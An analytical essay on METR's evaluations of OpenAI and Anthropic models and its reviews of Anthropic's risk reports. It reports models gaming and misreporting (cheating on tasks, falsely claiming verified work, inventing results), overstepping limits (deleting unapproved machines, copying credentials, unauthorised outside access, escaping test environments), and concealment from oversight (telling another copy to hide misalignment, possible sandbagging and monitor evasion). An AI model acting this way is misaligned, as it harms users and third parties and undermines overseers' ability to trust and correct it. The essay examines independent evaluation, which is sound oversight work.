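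In September 2024, METR had six days to test o1-preview, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length before answering. The model did no better than the best public model METR had already tested, but METR could not confidently put an upper bound on its abilities. This was because small changes to the scaffold, the program through which a model uses tools and works through a task in steps, had improved the results considerably, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable. With more time, METR might have found that the model was much more capable, or it might have found little improvement.

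METR had access to an early version of GPT-4.5 for seven days in February 2025, and said its results were not enough to rule out large risks. It had access to o3 and o4-mini for about three weeks that April, but used only simple scaffolds. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, METR expected that more effort would have produced higher scores.

### How long evaluators have had

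The blogger miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected published testing times with the help of an AI model and checked some of them by hand. The list includes only tests whose length someone disclosed, so it may not be typical of the industry. These are some of the entries:

| Model and release date | Evaluator | Time |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
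| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Mostly a single week |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 3 weeks according to METR, 15 days according to OpenAI |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
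| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

The two figures for o3 probably agree, since three weeks contain 15 working days. An appendix to the European code of practice calls at least 20 business days appropriate for most systemic risks and testing methods. The AEF-1 standard uses the same figure. None of the tests in the table lasted that long. GPT-5 came closest, because METR first received a version exactly four weeks before the release, although the evaluation took three weeks.

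A very short testing period may end without a conclusion. Apollo Research received its first version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026, twelve days before the release, and had less time than that to test it. Apollo gave no formal assessment. Anthropic's explanation, quoted by Miclchen, was that the experiments Apollo wanted would have taken a significant amount of time to develop. Withholding an assessment was more useful than hurriedly declaring the model safe, but Anthropic released the model without Apollo's opinion.

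How long an evaluator has access to a model is also a poor measure of what it can conclude. METR had access to o3 for about as long as GPT-5, but it could conclude more about GPT-5 because OpenAI gave it more information.

### GPT-5 and the assurance checklist

METR could not tell from testing GPT-5 whether OpenAI had trained the model to hide an ability. So for its evaluation in summer 2025, METR sent OpenAI a list of questions, which it called an assurance checklist.

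METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) called the GPT-5 evaluation a big step forward. OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. METR also used an AI model to review GPT-5's reasoning. The review helped METR determine that GPT-5 was unlikely to be deliberately underperforming, and it caught many cases of GPT-5 cheating on its tasks.

The public saw less of this than METR did. Lucas Sato, who works at METR, said it had redacted details and exact wording from the checklist, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report it had sent to OpenAI. He said that none of this had affected the conclusions. That is reassuring about METR's honesty, but readers still could not examine the wording of the answers, which matters because "We did not train the model to hide its reasoning" is a stronger assurance than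 "we are not aware of having done so".

### The forecast for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

METR was more open about the assurances in its next report on an OpenAI model. The report covered GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model for long coding tasks that OpenAI released in November 2025. METR wanted to know whether this model, or any that OpenAI might develop in the following six months, could create the danger of AI making AI researchers more than ten times as fast, or the danger of "rogue replication", in which an AI system obtains the money and computers it needs to run independently and avoids being shut down.

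METR's main measurement is the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled person. METR gives the model about 170 tasks, most of them in software, and fits a curve to its success rate. If a task takes a person t hours, the curve has the form

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where k controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the success rate is one half, so h is the time horizon.

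METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (95% confidence interval: 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes), compared with 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. It extrapolated from past growth and took a value near the top of the projected range, 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. It considered any time horizon below 20 hours too low to pose either danger, particularly because AI agents usually do worse in messy real-world situations than on tests.

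METR concluded that the model was a low-risk improvement on GPT-5, and that further development in the next six months would pose low risk if the trend held. But the forecast assumed no sudden breakthrough, and METR had no way to predict one from outside the company.

### What OpenAI assured METR

The conclusion also depended on OpenAI's answers to the checklist. METR published a summary of the answers beside the assumptions they supported, and stated that it had not independently verified the answers. The first two columns below paraphrase that summary, and the third gives the consequence if OpenAI's statement were false.

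| What METR assumed | What OpenAI told METR | What would follow if this were false |
|---|---|---|
| Training gave the model no incentive to hide information or mislead the test | OpenAI had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities | Anyone who undid the suppression would have a more capable model than METR measured |
| | Training put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning | Innocent-looking reasoning would be weak evidence, because the model might have learned to leave its real plans out |
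| The model is not much better than earlier ones at sandbagging or tampering | METR's measurements fit the trend in effective training compute, a measure of how much computing went into training | The model might have scored lower than its training predicts, a possible sign of sandbagging |
| | There is no particular reason to think GPT-5's reasoning is harder to monitor than METR would assume | METR's monitor could have missed signs of deception |
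| METR's results agree with what OpenAI's researchers know | No known evidence directly contradicts METR's core results | OpenAI would have evidence that the estimate or the conclusion was wrong |
| | OpenAI has shared any technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically | OpenAI's staff could get much more out of the model than METR did |
| The model has no unexpectedly easy way to sabotage evidence, safety or security at OpenAI | OpenAI does not rely on it for critical safety or evaluation work | The model could have distorted the test scores that METR used to check its own |
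| | It does no security-critical work without some human oversight | The model could weaken OpenAI's defences without anyone noticing |
| The assumptions behind the 20-hour limit are reasonable | OpenAI shared confidential information about them | The forecast could be too low, and readers could not tell by how much |

METR needs these statements to infer what the model can do at its best and what OpenAI's next models are likely to do, but not to report how the model did on its tasks.

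METR could indirectly check some of what it was told. It tried OpenAI's own Codex scaffold in case this made the model more capable, but the estimated time horizon fell below an hour. It also examined 81 records of the model's work that included its reasoning and found no sign of sandbagging. The monitoring program it used had previously caught 79% of artificial examples.

That second check is weaker than it looks because it depends on OpenAI's statement about training. If OpenAI had trained the model to hide its reasoning, the 81 records could have looked just as harmless.

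The sample was also small and did not cover most of the main tests. OpenAI had provided the visible reasoning without "zero data retention", an arrangement under which it keeps no copy of what an evaluator sends. An evaluator that uses secret tasks has good reason not to leave copies with the developer, which may be why METR did not run all of its tests with the visible reasoning.

OpenAI's assurance that there was no "direct" pressure on the model's reasoning does not rule out indirect pressure. For example, rewarding only the final answers could teach the model habits that spread to its reasoning. The statement about monitoring refers to GPT-5, although METR was assessing its successor. That may be a mistake in METR's summary, or OpenAI may have meant both models.

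However, only a large omission by OpenAI would have overturned METR's conclusion. When METR counted all successful cheating as legitimate and removed seven tasks that seemed faulty, the time horizon rose only to about 5 hours 15 minutes, which METR still considered far from concerning. The conclusion would probably have survived even if OpenAI had withheld a technique that made the model 50% better.

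The forecast was more fragile because it relied on METR's assumption that OpenAI might have had similarly capable models in internal use about 60 days before this release. If the true figure was four months longer and time horizons were doubling every four months, the faster of the two trends METR has measured, the projection for April 2026 would double to almost 27 hours, well above the 20-hour limit. METR chose the 60-day figure before OpenAI told it anything on the subject, and said that confidential information later made it more confident in the limit. Readers have to trust METR on this, and METR trusted OpenAI to have given it accurate information.

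OpenAI would have taken a considerable risk by lying to METR, since its own employees could have exposed the lie. Honest mistakes are a more likely problem, and one occurred during this test. On 11 November, OpenAI told METR that the version it had received four days earlier was final. The next day, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected the results and said METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR did so and sent OpenAI a draft report on 14 November. If OpenAI had found the bug a week later, METR would have unknowingly published measurements of a faulty set-up.

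The GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report also omits the danger that the model might sabotage OpenAI, because a convincing assessment might require METR to work much more closely with the company. METR had considered this danger for GPT-5.

### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

In its *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025), METR set out a plan to look beyond single models and assess the risk of losing control of AI across the whole industry. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a first attempt, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and answered questions about how they used and monitored AI.

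OpenAI updated its answers to key parts of that questionnaire when METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI released this model in June 2026, at first only to a small group of partners because the US government had asked it to. METR also received:

- the final version of the model;
- a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual refusals;
- the model's raw chain of thought;
- a guide to setting up Codex for outside assessors.

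This was far more than METR's team had received for GPT-4. The team had the right version of the model, could read its reasoning and knew something about how OpenAI's staff used it. But the main measurement still failed, for a reason that had little to do with access.

METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard scaffold. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the secret tests METR would use to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR noted that the wording of its prompts and instructions can affect how often models cheat.

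METR had to decide how to count these runs, and the answer changed the result enormously:

| How METR counted runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Not given, because METR's tasks cannot reliably measure such a long horizon |

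The interval for the middle estimate runs from less than two working days to more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. Counting cheating as success raised the estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol more than twentyfold, whereas it had raised the estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max only from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 50 minutes.

As a simplified example, suppose that METR has ten tasks that each take a person 16 hours. A model solves three honestly, cheats on five and fails two. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure and 80% if it counts as success. If METR leaves out the five tasks on which the model cheated, the rate is three out of five, or 60%.

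METR's published figures for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max imply a k of about 0.8 in the formula above. With that value, the three success rates give time horizons of roughly 6, 26 and 86 hours. Because the curve is so shallow, a modest change in the success rate on long tasks changes the time horizon a lot. Leaving runs out also reduces the evidence. In the real test, METR lost all its data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, which explains much of the interval's width.

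None of the three methods is clearly right. Counting cheating as failure probably underestimates the model, because it might have been able to do the work without the shortcut. Counting it as success gives credit for a skill METR was not trying to measure, although finding hidden answers takes some ability. Leaving the runs out avoids both problems only if the model would have done as well on those tasks as on similar ones, but it may well have cheated most on the tasks it found hardest.

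The uncertainty also makes METR's earlier forecast hard to judge. The 11.3-hour estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, about two months after the forecast ended, is well below the 20-hour limit, but the other two estimates are far above it. METR had also changed its set of tasks by then, so the comparison is only rough.

### Judging the model against a public threshold

METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. METR could reach this conclusion because the threshold was public and OpenAI had given it evidence besides the failed measurement.

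A model reaches the Critical threshold if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it speeds up progress between generations of models to the extent described in OpenAI's framework. Both are far beyond a model that merely helps researchers. METR used the long-term trend in AI abilities and the model's scores on other tests, which OpenAI had shared, and judged that the model was not significantly better than the best existing ones at software and research. If so, the model could not be close to Critical, whichever estimate of its time horizon was most accurate.

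The reasoning is sound, but it works only because the threshold is so far away that even an imprecise estimate can show the model hasn't reached it. If OpenAI had kept the threshold's definition private, METR could still have called the model unlikely to cause a disaster, as it had with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but it could not have told the public whether the model had crossed OpenAI's own threshold. If OpenAI had kept its scores private, METR would have had little more than three estimates that differed by a factor of more than twenty.

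METR did not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had reached the lower threshold, High. OpenAI applies its release condition to models that reach High, and Critical also requires safeguards during development. METR's conclusion therefore covered the threshold that could have stopped work on the model, but not the one that could have delayed its release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) rated the model below High in self-improvement, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) repeated this rating at the full release in July. The public had only OpenAI's statements and its own test results to support that rating. The lack of outside confirmation mattered more by the autumn, when OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached High.

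OpenAI had also just changed its tests for self-improvement. It dropped one set because models were scoring too close to the maximum and another because some of its problems turned out to be unsolvable. The new tests included 41 real bugs that had taken OpenAI's researchers hours or days to fix, and OpenAI reported that its best models still solved only some of the difficult ones. Replacing bad tests is sensible, but it makes long-term progress harder for outsiders to follow.

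According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, a researcher gave GPT-5.6 Sol a loosely worded request to run part of a smaller model's training, which meant finding the right settings, choosing suitable chips, starting the training program and checking that everything was working. OpenAI researcher Kathy Shi said that a team of senior researchers might previously have done this, and that an automated researcher now felt "pretty close".

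This does not contradict METR. Running an existing training program takes skill, but deciding what to train and why is a larger part of research. OpenAI found that the model often fell back on a narrow set of strategies when it had to design the training itself. Still, if OpenAI's staff thought an automated researcher was close, an outside opinion on the High threshold would have been valuable.

Public thresholds also have to be clear enough to use. The essay *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* criticizes OpenAI for not defining a generation of improvement or saying how many months count as "several". It proposes that OpenAI halt when an independent body judges that METR's time horizon for a model has passed two months.

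A numerical limit would be easier to apply, but GPT-5.6 Sol shows a difficulty with setting it at two months of full-time work, or around 330 hours. The model was far below that by METR's usual method and possibly close to it if cheating counted as success. The interval for the middle estimate included 330 hours. A numerical limit would need to specify how to count cheating and what happens when the measurement fails.

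The essay's point about who does the judging is stronger. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, which was released two months before GPT-5.6 Sol, listed an outside evaluator for every category of danger in the framework except self-improvement. The Critical threshold was just as public then, but no outside evaluator used it in that card.

### What the incidents could show

METR focused on what GPT-5.6 Sol could do, because it thought ability was the more important limit on the danger from current models. But OpenAI also told METR about cases in which the model had misbehaved inside the company.

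OpenAI published three such cases in its system card. A user had authorised the model to delete three virtual machines, which are simulated computers. When it could not find them, it chose three others without asking, and may have destroyed unsaved work. In another case, it wrote in a research draft that it had computed and verified an equation, knowing that it had not. To keep a job running, it also copied login credentials between machines without permission.

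METR learned of at least one kind of incident unlike the three cases in the system card. It wrote that the incidents included attempts to instruct another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misalignment. This is arguably more worrying than any of the three cases, because deleting the wrong machine may be mere carelessness. The public learned about it because OpenAI told METR and METR was able to publish it.

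METR found the incidents reassuring on the whole. The model had misbehaved fairly openly, and OpenAI had noticed and reported it. METR therefore thought OpenAI would probably also notice more dangerous tendencies, such as systematic attempts to gain power. It partly credited OpenAI's extensive monitoring and its practice of not training models to make their reasoning look better.

This argument has some merit, but monitors that catch clumsy misbehaviour could still miss more skilful misbehaviour, and nobody can count the incidents they miss. METR acknowledged this problem, writing that it might become more worried if future models misbehave much less, because they could have learned to evade detection.

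Apollo Research faced a similar difficulty when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol for scheming. The model mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. OpenAI cautioned that the rate might have fallen because the model was less aware of the tests or because its awareness was less visible.

OpenAI published one measurement that helps a little: how often a model could control its own reasoning when told to, for example by avoiding certain words. When the reasoning was about 5,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), GPT-5.5 succeeded 0.4% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 1.3%. A model that controls its reasoning so rarely would probably struggle to hide a plan in it, though the rate roughly tripled in one generation. The measurement is better than an assurance because outsiders can question the figure and, if they have access to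 the reasoning, repeat the test.

METR concluded that a traditional test before release can never establish whether models are simply getting better at evading the monitors. Establishing this requires deep access to a company's internal systems, which METR did not have in June 2026.

### OpenAI's right to block conclusions

METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its reports. METR said it had an informal understanding that these teams would check only for confidential information and not judge its conclusions about safety. The review did not lead METR to change its conclusions or tone.

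METR wrote that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on nonpublic information. METR could freely publish the parts that depended only on public information. For GPT-5.6 Sol, that would presumably include time horizons, which anyone could measure once the model was on sale. It would not include conclusions that depended on the reported incidents, any unpublished scores or the answers to the questionnaire.

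If METR had reached the opposite conclusion, it would have had to rely on what OpenAI had told it in confidence, because the three time horizons could not have shown that the model was Critical. OpenAI could have prevented METR from publishing that warning. A developer can legally suppress more of an evaluator's conclusions when the evaluator relies more on confidential information.

This does not make METR's conclusion false. OpenAI could have stopped METR from publishing, but it could not have made METR write something it did not believe. However, readers who see a favourable report cannot know whether they would have seen an unfavourable one. Nor could they infer an unfavourable report from METR's silence, which could have an innocent explanation. The system card for GPT-5.5 included no outsider's assessment of self-improvement, and a reader could not have told from its absence alone whether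 OpenAI had not asked for one or had not published it.

One of the contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025 lifts confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets. OpenAI described the excerpts as illustrative, so METR's terms may differ. A warning two years late would be of little use, because OpenAI replaced GPT-5.6 Sol as its most capable model within about ten weeks.

METR accepted these terms partly because it thinks developers should be able to share technical details with outsiders without those details spreading further, and may reasonably check a report for accidental disclosures. It also wanted to try out assessment methods without first negotiating a formal oversight relationship. Without the agreement, METR would probably not have had the raw reasoning, the internal incidents or the questionnaire answers, and its report would have been less restricted but much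 less informative.

METR also warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability" on which the public could rely. OpenAI's summary of METR's report omitted this warning, which a company is unlikely to repeat in its own account. The summary did say that METR had found unusually frequent cheating and did not consider its measurement robust, and it linked to the full report. But it left out all three time horizons, the finding about the Critical threshold and METR's worry that later models might learn to evade detection. It also suggested that the cheating might partly reflect "improved instruction following", which does not fit a model that had broken the rules of its tasks.

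## METR's reviews of risk reports with confidential evidence

With OpenAI, METR ran the tests and wrote the report, and the company confidentially supplied missing information. Since 2025, METR has also reviewed risk reports written by Anthropic, which argue that the company's models are safe enough. Anthropic removes confidential material before publishing them. METR reads the full text, questions Anthropic's staff, and tells the public whether the argument holds and whether the removed passages matter.

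### The pilot review of October 2025

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) was the company's first report of this kind, written as practice for duties that its safety framework might later impose. It covered sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic considered nine ways this could happen with Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors. The company concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible, mainly because Opus 4 was unreliable on long tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex ones, and probably had no stable dangerous goals.

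On 20 August 2025, Anthropic gave a small team at METR a draft of the report showing the passages it planned to remove and their replacements. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the team could discuss the draft with Anthropic's staff in a shared chat channel. It also received a critique by an internal Anthropic team, sample data from earlier alignment tests, and the evidence Anthropic had used to decide that Opus 4 was below a higher capability threshold. Anthropic let METR talk to Apollo Research about its tests of an early version of the model.

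METR then sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm, like the one it had sent OpenAI about GPT-5. This time it tried to check the answers. It asked Anthropic to let employees read them, so that anyone who knew of an error could object, and it got permission to interview employees who had not seen the answers. Anthropic posted an open call for volunteers, whom METR could contact privately. METR had done only one of these interviews before publication, and it found no substantial inconsistencies.

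One interview is a weak check. If one in five of the relevant employees would know about a particular mistake in the answers, a single interview would have a 20% chance of finding it, while ten would have an almost 90% chance.

Asking for more detail worked better. Anthropic first answered that its training put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. When METR asked about the extent of this pressure, Anthropic investigated, found that it might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The correction matters because innocent-looking reasoning is less reassuring when training has put pressure on it. Anthropic's first answer looks like an honest mistake, but it would have gone uncorrected if METR had not asked for more detail.

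METR's main reservation was that Opus 4 could in theory be doing a good deal of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that never appeared in its written thoughts, and that Anthropic's tests would not necessarily have exposed this. METR still considered it unlikely, partly because the model's abilities were so limited, and agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low. An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant issues and seventeen minor ones. Anthropic fixed many of them before the final review, which listed three significant issues and nine minor ones.

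METR tried to indicate wherever confidential evidence had influenced its conclusions. For example, it disclosed that Anthropic had privately acknowledged some training pressure on the model's reasoning, though METR could not publish Anthropic's answers.

Anthropic also asked METR to judge the redactions. METR considered how much Anthropic had removed, whether the stated reasons were right, whether the company had fairly balanced its own interests against the public's, and whether anything missing affected METR's disagreements with the report. It found the redactions small and justified. They covered technical details of training, differences between models and the state of internal research. Anthropic had marked each one where it occurred.

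Only one group of redactions was material to METR's assessment. It contained estimates of the increase in effective compute from earlier models to Opus 4, and details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. At METR's suggestion, the public version disclosed that METR had received this information. METR could not directly verify the compute estimates.

### Two reviews of Claude Opus 4.6

METR started reviewing Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 on 11 February 2026, six days after the model's release, and published its findings on 12 March. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low but not negligible. METR added that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic did not have that evidence when it decided to release the model.

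METR asked more than two dozen questions this time, and Anthropic revised the report in response. METR then published separate reviews of the original and revised reports, and recommended reading the review of the original. This was an improvement on the pilot, in which the public saw only the problems that remained after Anthropic's revisions.

METR objected that Anthropic had treated reinforcement learning as almost the only likely source of dangerous goals, when such goals could also arise in other stages of training. After Anthropic's revision, METR dropped this objection, another significant one and six minor ones.

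The second version of METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) kept METR's main disagreement with Anthropic, giving a verdict of "uncertain" on the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from an alignment assessment like Anthropic's. Anthropic argued that its alignment tests were hard to game because it generated many of the scenarios afresh for each run. METR expected the model to recognise them as artificial anyway, and wanted Anthropic to measure how often this happened and how it changed the model's behaviour. METR also knew of minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed, and suspected there was more.

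Some of the most useful exchanges between Anthropic and METR do not appear in Anthropic's report. In one, Anthropic privately told METR about methodological problems with a test of whether Opus 4.6 could complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention. The model had scored worryingly well, but Anthropic said the true score was probably lower. This slightly reduced METR's concern about the model, though METR also came to think it slightly more likely that Anthropic's other experiments contained undiscovered errors.

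Anthropic had removed five passages from the public report. METR found all five removals reasonable, although it thought some information from one could have been public. It did not judge whether facts it had learned only in correspondence belonged in the report. This is a serious gap, because a review of redactions doesn't cover awkward facts that a company leaves out from the start.

A reviewer also cannot consider evidence that the developer has not found. In August 2026, Anthropic was collecting transcripts to share with METR when it noticed a set that an earlier search for incidents had missed. These transcripts showed that in January an early version of Opus 4.6 had gained unauthorised access to a real outside organisation's systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), this happened in a hacking test that was mistakenly connected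 to the internet, and the model had been told everything was simulated. Anthropic then widened its search from about 141,000 transcripts to 481 million and found nothing else as serious.

Neither Anthropic nor METR knew about this incident when METR assessed the model in March. Knowing about it might not have changed METR's verdict, since the model did not cause the mistaken connection. But Anthropic found the incident only because it was preparing records for an outsider. This benefit of outside review depends little on the reviewer's opinion.

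### The staff survey

METR's harshest review, in May 2026, was of a different Anthropic report, which argued that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research. Opus 4.6 had scored too high on most of Anthropic's automated tests for them to be informative, so the argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

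Anthropic wrote that none of the participants believed it met this threshold. Five had first given less reassuring answers, and Anthropic followed up with them. In March, METR understood that all five had then changed their answers. While METR was preparing the May review, Anthropic told it that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) called the published result inaccurate. METR expected Anthropic to correct the result, and removed the complaint from an updated version of the review.

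The survey had larger problems than the miscount. The most reassuring answer employees could give was that replacement was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all sixteen had thought the chance was 40%, Anthropic would have recorded sixteen reassuring answers. Employees could also see from the survey's title and introduction that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had reached a higher safety level, which might have influenced their replies.

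METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use in which nobody had credibly reported the model automating a dangerous field of research. In its summary of the original review, METR (2026) wrote that with only Anthropic's evidence, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. Someone who read only that METR "agreed" would have missed the most important finding, that Anthropic's evidence was not enough to support its conclusion.

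### The August 2026 risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covered models that existed by 15 July, including an unreleased one identified only as "Model 2". One of its stated limitations was that models might recognise tests more often than Anthropic believed, which had been METR's main objection in March.

METR reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's Risk Report in October, with less evidence than in the pilot. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the work as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned Anthropic's methodology but affirmed that the risk was low. METR made minor changes in response to Anthropic's feedback but did not alter its conclusions.

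METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data before publishing its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 5 November. Anthropic had said in August that its models had not reached its early warning threshold, the point at which AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed the threshold already.

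METR estimated that by October Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. On that basis, AI alone would have turned one year of progress into 1.8 years, slightly short of the threshold. The same calculation gives 1.24 years at the bottom of METR's range and 2.6 at the top. The models under review were also three months older than these figures. It was therefore reasonable to say "plausibly", and a modest change in the 80% figure could have changed the answer.

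The public can't properly examine that number because Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind it, including most of the evidence METR found most convincing, as Rodriguez noted in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. METR acknowledged that people would have to rely on its judgement more than was ideal. According to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra went further than the review and wrote that the threshold seemed to have been crossed already.

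Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, which would increase the danger METR was worried about. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis, including how the company measured up against its framework.

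The second reason for hiding evidence is a good one, but it applies most strongly to the best evidence about what makes AI research faster. Outsiders will therefore tend to see weaker evidence on the question where they most need strong evidence.

The five reviews differed a good deal in what METR saw and in how much control Anthropic had over METR's own text:

| Review published | Confidential evidence METR used | Anthropic's control over METR's text | What Anthropic removed from it |
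|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Full report, internal critique, written answers, calls with staff, one structured interview | Review before publication, which both sides understood as a check for confidential information | Nothing |
| March 2026 | Full report, internal critique, answers to more than two dozen questions | Redaction and a general veto | METR reworded one minor point to reveal less |
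| May 2026 | Supplement on the evidence, survey questions, internal critique | Redaction and a general veto | Nothing |
| October 2026 | Internal version of the report only | Redaction and a general veto | Nothing |
| November 2026 | Private version of the report, internal data, interviews | Redaction of non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most useful in its wider assessment |

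### Four companies at once

In the Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, METR itself set the question and applied it to Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It tested their internal models, read the models' chains of thought and sent each company a questionnaire. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then approved which non-public evidence could appear in the public report, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*.

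METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", which METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge. METR did not think the agents could hide a large rogue deployment from an active investigation or protect it from a determined effort to shut it down. But in a passage quoted in Futurism's *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced* (2026), it warned that this could change quickly.

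80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) explains the finding in terms of motive, means and opportunity. Developers train agents to finish tasks, so an agent that runs out of computing power has a reason to take more. On one very hard programming task, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts. The agents' means were more limited, because they made poor judgements without quick feedback. Opus 4.7 was given $5,000, internet access and four days to make as much money as possible, and it earned nothing in any of four runs.

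A model's opportunity to cause harm depends on the company using it. The same model could be fairly safe where staff limit its permissions and watch it closely but dangerous where they don't, and a pre-release test wouldn't show the difference. METR could see part of this difference because it asked how the companies worked. A METR researcher also spent three weeks inside Anthropic looking for weaknesses in its oversight. He found several, including some that a model could have exploited if it had known about them. Anthropic fixed at least one within a day of its discovery.

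With the wider scope, METR also found a pattern of agents deliberately acting against their users' intentions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR documented 44 such incidents, including agents escaping from test environments, inventing results and covering their tracks. A reader who saw three such cases in one company's system card could reasonably blame that company's training, but incidents across several developers suggest a more general cause.

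80,000 Hours argued that transparency laws don't cover this kind of risk because they apply only when a company starts selling a model. This is mostly true of public disclosures, but California receives confidential summaries of the risks from internal use.

Only METR and the companies can know what the approval process kept out. According to 80,000 Hours, METR did not disclose whether it tested Claude Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's most capable known model. A company with weaker oversight than its rivals would have had a reason to withhold evidence of the difference. A conclusion that applied to all four companies was probably easier to approve than a ranking.

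Openness can also make a company look worse. The detailed findings about weak oversight came from Anthropic because it had let METR's researcher in, and 80,000 Hours warned readers not to infer that Anthropic was uniquely vulnerable. If customers and journalists ignore that warning, other companies will learn to keep researchers out. On the other hand, the four competitors probably would not have handed over this much without a right of approval. Each of them at least learned about its own weaknesses from its private report.

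### Who sets the terms

A developer that writes its own risk report decides which dangers to discuss and what counts as success. METR did not review the chemical and biological sections of Anthropic's February report, and acknowledged that it lacked the expertise to compare automation in those fields with automation in AI research.

METR has shown that a reviewer can challenge which question a developer addresses, as well as how the developer answers it. Anthropic's February argument was about whether AI could fully automate research. METR objected in May that AI could dangerously speed up research while people still chose its direction. By August, Anthropic had updated its threshold for automated research, and the November disagreement was about speed. METR may not have caused the change, but its objection was public before Anthropic's next report.

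Choosing the reviewer is harder to defend. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* complained that companies still have considerable control over what outsiders see, which risks they investigate and what the public learns. When the August report came out, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its right to request an outside review of it, as thezvi (2026) noted in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Whether a review is compulsory depends partly on whether a model has crossed the AI research threshold. Anthropic judges this first, and METR's November review suggests that Anthropic may have got it wrong.

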